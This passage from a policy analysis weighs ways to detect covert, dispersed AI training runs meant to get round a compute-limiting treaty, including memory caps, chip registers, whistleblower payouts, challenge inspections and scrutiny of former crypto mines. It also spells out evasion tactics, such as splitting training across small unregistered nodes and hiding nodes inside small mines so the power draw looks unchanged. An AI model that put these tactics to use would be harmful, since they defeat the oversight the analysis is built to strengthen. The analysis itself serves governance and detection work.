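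Rahman also discusses chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, and chips that exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. He says the second mechanism would block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but that seems doubtful, because DiLoCo was designed for slow connections, which a limit on high-speed links wouldn't affect. Neither mechanism exists on current hardware, and manufacturers can't add them to many of the chips already sold. An evader could use those older chips alongside new ones.

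### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI's original proposal defined a cluster by its computing power alone, which favoured older chips with a lot of memory. Rahman's 50-chip A100 nodes have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for sixteen H100s. An evader with such a node could train a model of up to about 240 billion parameters without splitting it between sites.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which reduces the largest unregistered A100 node from 50 chips to 16. According to Rahman, it also cuts the largest model that fits on one node to about 91 billion parameters. Larger models would have to be split between nodes, which would further reduce efficiency. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman estimates that it raises the cost by about half. Neither increase would stop a wealthy developer. The fivefold increase in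 nodes may matter more, because each node needs premises, equipment and people.

### Informants and inspections

Each additional person who knows about a hidden run might report it. Rahman argues that dispersed training is especially vulnerable to this because hundreds of sites need far more installers and technicians than one building. Whistleblower programmes also work with existing chips.

The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would apply this idea to chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. The government would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not punish staff for making them.

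The chance that an insider reports a run depends on the run's size. MIRI writes of "tens of thousands of nodes", but Rahman's simulation needs only 34 nodes for 10^25 FLOP and two for 10^24. If 20 people knew about a run and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. With five people it would be 23 per cent. A careful developer would lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them little.

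Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to suspected sites. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear arms treaty that let the United States and Russia each inspect the other 18 times a year. Each country knew where the other's main missile bases were, but a hidden node could be in any commercial building, so AI inspectors would need a lead first. Rahman also advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after losing a node.

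### Rahman's ranking and its critics

Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against private developers and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
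| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman prefers the last four because dispersal makes them more effective. An evader can disguise each site's traffic or electricity use, but every extra site requires more chips, money and staff. The argument is sound, and the smuggling cases support it, since most of their published evidence came from transactions and people. The ratings are his judgments rather than measurements.

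Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties most need are the least developed, and warns that chip production may spread to more countries before those mechanisms are ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest measures to start, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the loyalty of those involved. Their study covers runs that use thousands of chips for months, so a 544-chip run would fall outside it.

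Secret training would be hardest to detect if a government backed it. Rahman concedes that no single measure would defeat a determined government, though he thinks a combination of measures could expose one. Mining in Xinjiang seems to have survived for years because local officials tolerated it. A government that wanted a secret model could actively protect its developer by keeping chips off the register and refusing inspections.

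### Miners' graphics cards and buildings

Ethereum's switch away from proof of work in 2022 freed a huge number of GPUs, and no register recorded where they went. Most are poorly suited to training large models, because they have too little memory and mining rigs usually connect their cards by slow links. MIRI's memory limit also excludes them, because it counts only a fast type of memory that ordinary gaming cards lack. They could still help train smaller models, as consumer GPUs did in Avraham and colleagues' run.

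Wu explains that Bitcoin mining companies sell or lease their buildings, cooling, grid connections and other infrastructure to AI companies. Eleven listed mining companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, enough for roughly 2 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Some lease space to cloud companies, while others, such as IREN, run Nvidia chips themselves.

These large conversions are easy to oversee. The companies publish their capacity in filings with the US financial regulator, and their leases are worth billions of dollars. Many mine owners agreed to use less power when the grid was short, but operators of AI data centres want a constant supply, so an owner who converts a mine has to renegotiate its connection with the grid operator. However, Wu finds that no public source tracks the total mining capacity that has moved to AI.

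A small former mine could be a good place to hide AI chips. A 20-kilowatt AI node uses about as much electricity as six mining machines, so replacing six machines with one node would leave the site's load almost unchanged, and a utility that had already classified the customer as a miner would see nothing new. The 60-kilowatt site in Pathum Thani could have powered three nodes.

Knowing that a site is a mine can also help an inspector, because a miner's income and internet use are predictable. Sixty kilowatts of machines averaging 20 J/TH should produce 3,000 TH/s, which the miner's pool could confirm. If the pool recorded only 2,000 TH/s, the shortfall would correspond to 20 kW, the power of one node. Old or faulty machines could produce the same shortfall, so the inspector would need to know which models were on site. The inspector could also check traffic. A small mine needs very little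 data, so a site that began to exchange 40 Mbit/s day and night would no longer look like a mine.
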